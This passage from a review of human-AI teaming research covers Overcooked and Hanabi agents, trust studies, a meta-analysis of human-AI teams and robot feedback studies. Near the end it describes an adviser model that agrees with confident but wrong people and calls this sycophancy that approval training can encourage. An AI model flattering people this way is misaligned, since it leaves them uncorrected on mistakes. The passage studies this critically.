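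| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With the helpful agents, the less skilled group did better on all four personal goals than the top players did with the original agents. Players also preferred the helpful agents overall, probably in part because of small courtesies such as leaving a monster for the person to defeat.

The fall in wins is less certain, but probably real. Each person played 20 matches. If they played ten with each kind of agent, the differences are eight wins out of 150 for the top players and six out of 150 for the others, which could easily be chance. But the helpful agents also won slightly less often in simulations, where each agent played 10,000 games.

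The agents' goals came from a survey and were measured with the game's own statistics, and a program that had learned to play like a top player took the person's place. The study shows that an agent can learn to make the game better for its teammate, and that the team may win less often as a result. Because nobody praised or corrected the agents during training, the study doesn't show what live feedback would have added.

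### Practising without people

If a program can simulate the human partner, a designer may not need human feedback. The agent can practise with many simulated partners before working with a real person.

In the 2019 Overcooked study, agents trained with copies of themselves coordinated badly with people. Carroll and colleagues got better results by training an agent with a model of human play built from recordings of people. In 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by Strouse and colleagues, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that doesn't need those recordings. It trains a group of agents and saves copies of each at several stages of training. A new agent then practises with all the saved copies, so its partners range in skill from beginner to expert.

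*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds a way to recognise what kind of partner the agent is playing with. Its agent, TALENTS, learns in four steps:

1. A neural network studies recordings of simulated players and learns to predict their next actions from their recent behaviour.
2. The system sorts the styles of play it has found into groups.
3. The agent practises with partners generated from each group and learns a suitable response to each.
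4. With a new partner, the agent keeps comparing what the partner does with what each group would have done, and plays the response to the group that fits best.

People change their minds during a game, so in the fourth step the agent must not become too certain of its partner's style. Suppose there are two styles, fetching onions and fetching plates, and partners make the move that matches their style 90% of the time. After 20 onion moves in a row, an agent that only accumulated evidence would need 21 plate moves before it favoured the other style. TALENTS avoids this by sharing a little of its confidence equally among all styles after every move. If it shares out 10%, two plate moves are enough.

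In an online experiment, 119 people played a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person played one four-minute round with TALENTS and one with each of two other agents that had also trained without human data. Teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also trusted TALENTS more than the simpler of the other two, and found it smoother to work with.

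In Forced Coordination, the layout in which neither cook can finish a soup alone, the simplest agent did better than TALENTS with simulated partners. The researchers think that practising with many poor partners left TALENTS with too few successes to learn from. TALENTS can also adapt only to people who play somewhat like the partners it practised with. None of the three agents had learned from people, so the experiment shows that an agent can be a good teammate without human feedback, but not whether feedback would have improved TALENTS.

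Simulated practice can also prepare an agent for larger groups. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested its agent in teams of two and three. People generally rated the agent above earlier learned agents for trust, satisfaction, smooth teamwork and fair division of work, but human teammates were still a high standard to match.

An agent that follows a few good rules can be harder to outperform than an earlier learned agent. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 students each herded virtual cows into a circle with one of three artificial partners. The partners moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow.

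| Partner | How it chose a cow | Likeness to people working in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules that researchers had derived from watching people | Closest |
| Trained beside the rule-based agent | Learned from the task reward with a human-like partner | In between |
| Trained with copies of itself | Learned from the task reward | Least close |

One rule was to go first to the farther of two cows standing in line with the circle and collect the nearer one on the way back. The rules had their biggest advantage with five cows, the largest number tested. People's movements stayed much the same whichever partner they had. But bin Kamruddin and colleagues measured how closely teams resembled human pairs, so their results don't show which team finished first. Their agent also trained with a program that followed human-like rules rather than with a person.

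NestRL trains agents with simulated partners that adapt. When real people played with these agents, they delivered a salad in more of their games than when they played with agents trained by an earlier method. This is direct evidence that simulated practice can improve joint results, at least in small cooking games, whereas much of the evidence for human feedback covers only the agent's own performance.

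### Good scores and disliked partners

A team can score well while the person dislikes the agent. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with each of two agents (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). SmartBot followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Other-Play had learned by reinforcement learning and was designed to work with partners that were not part of its training. The players did not know which agent was which.

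There was no clear difference in score between teams playing with SmartBot and those playing with the learned agent. But people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including which agent they trusted more and understood better. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants hated playing with the learned agent even when the team scored well.

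People tended to rate the team's play higher when its score was higher, but the link was weak. The correlation was about 0.28, so the score explains only around 8% of the variation in those ratings. Ratings of the agent's own play had no clear connection with the score. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, whichever agent came second, probably because people were learning. If the researchers hadn't alternated the order of the agents, they could have mistaken that improvement for a better agent.

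This result shows that the game score leaves out something people care about. It isn't a failure of human reward, because Other-Play had not learned from anyone's feedback. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a follow-up study of 241 people by the same research group, looked for measures that could capture what the score misses without asking people during training. The final score again predicted people's preferences only weakly. The variety of an agent's actions, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves predicted them better.

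In Hanabi, discarding a card that the agent knows it could play is an obviously bad move. It may barely affect the final score, but a partner might reasonably wonder what else the agent has misunderstood. A program can detect such moves, so they would be easy to penalise. How well an agent plays with other programs is, by itself, a less reliable guide to whether people will prefer it. People preferred SmartBot to Other-Play in the earlier study, although Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with a range of other agents and SmartBot averaged 10.4.

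Researchers are also trying to measure people's experience of working with AI teammates more carefully. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the partnership feels like a team. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The human partner is a useful comparison because people may dislike some things about the game whoever they play with.

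Trust may depend on whether an agent acts on the preferences it learns. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) compared robots that did not learn the person's preferences, learned them without acting on them, or learned them and adapted. On one measure of trust, the adaptive robot's ratings differed clearly from those of both other robots, but on another they differed clearly only from those of the robot that did not learn preferences.

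### Can the team beat its better member?

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI is discouraging. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. An analysis of 52 clinical studies found that doctors and AI almost never achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths. Experienced doctors gained almost nothing when they received the AI's advice as a separate step.

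*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) offers one explanation for such results. In the paper's model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident.

Suppose a cook judges whether fish is fresh. The cook is confident about half of the fish and judges 90% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. One AI adviser is right 95% of the time when the cook is confident, while another always agrees with the cook in those cases. Both are right 80% of the time when the cook is unsure. If the cook and the more accurate adviser make mistakes independently, they agree on 86% of the fish the cook is confident about, so the cook follows its advice on 86% of the rest.

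| | Correct when working alone | Correct when advising the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 75% | – |
| More accurate adviser | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Adviser that agrees with a confident cook | 85% | 85% |

The team with the more accurate adviser performs worse than the team with the less accurate one, because the adviser's disagreements with the cook reduce the cook's trust in it, which it needs later. Both teams perform better than the cook alone, but neither performs better than the more accurate adviser alone.

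The agreeable adviser never corrects the cook when the cook is confident but wrong. In this model that does no harm, because the cook would have ignored the correction. A real cook might listen, in which case the adviser's agreement would be the kind of sycophancy that training on approval can encourage.

Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that specialises in the cases they find hard. Switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary model. The test used real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but simulated their responses to the advice.

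The meta-analysis provides only indirect evidence about human feedback. It compares teams with their better member working alone, whereas measuring the effect of feedback requires comparing a team whose agent learned from people with one whose agent didn't. Feedback could greatly improve a team that still performs worse than the AI alone. In the airport simulation, a person controlling the drones won 64% of games, and the drones alone won about 80%. If feedback raised a team's win rate from 70% to 78%, the team would improve but still win less often than the drones alone.

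Comparing a team with its better member also makes most sense for jobs that either member could do alone, such as judging fish. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so any pair that delivers one soup beats its better member, even if the two work together poorly.

Moghaddam and Alipour recommend following the same partners over repeated sessions and comparing the team with its better member each time. Researchers would still need to compare the team with one whose agent received no feedback to show the effect of the feedback.

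### What the figures leave out

Companies can collect feedback during ordinary work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its code suggestions on which ones programmers accept or reject. This takes programmers almost no extra effort, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the team performs better. Suppose a model shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 40, while a more cautious model shows 50 and the programmer accepts 30. The acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the programmer gets ten fewer useful suggestions. That may still be an improvement if the unwanted suggestions were distracting. To find out, the company would have to measure how long the whole job took and whether the finished code worked.

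Research on robots has a similar gap. The review by Coroiu and colleagues began with 199 records and kept 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. The table shows how many studies the review cites for each kind of measurement.

| What researchers measured | Studies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How much feedback people gave | 8 |
| How efficiently the robot learned | 7 |
| How well the robot did its task | 7 |
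| How satisfied people were | 5 |
| People's mental workload | 5 |
| How well people did their own main task | 2 |
| Trust | 1 |
| How safe people felt | 1 |

The review accepted only studies that looked at effects on both the robot and the person, so measurements of the person are probably even rarer across the field. Half of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants, and even the larger ones did not recruit people representative of those who would use the robots.

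The third row from the bottom matters most for a team. A worker who rates a robot while sorting crates may teach it to deliver them perfectly, but giving the ratings may cause the worker to sort fewer crates. Eighteen of the 20 studies did not measure how giving feedback affected the person's own work.
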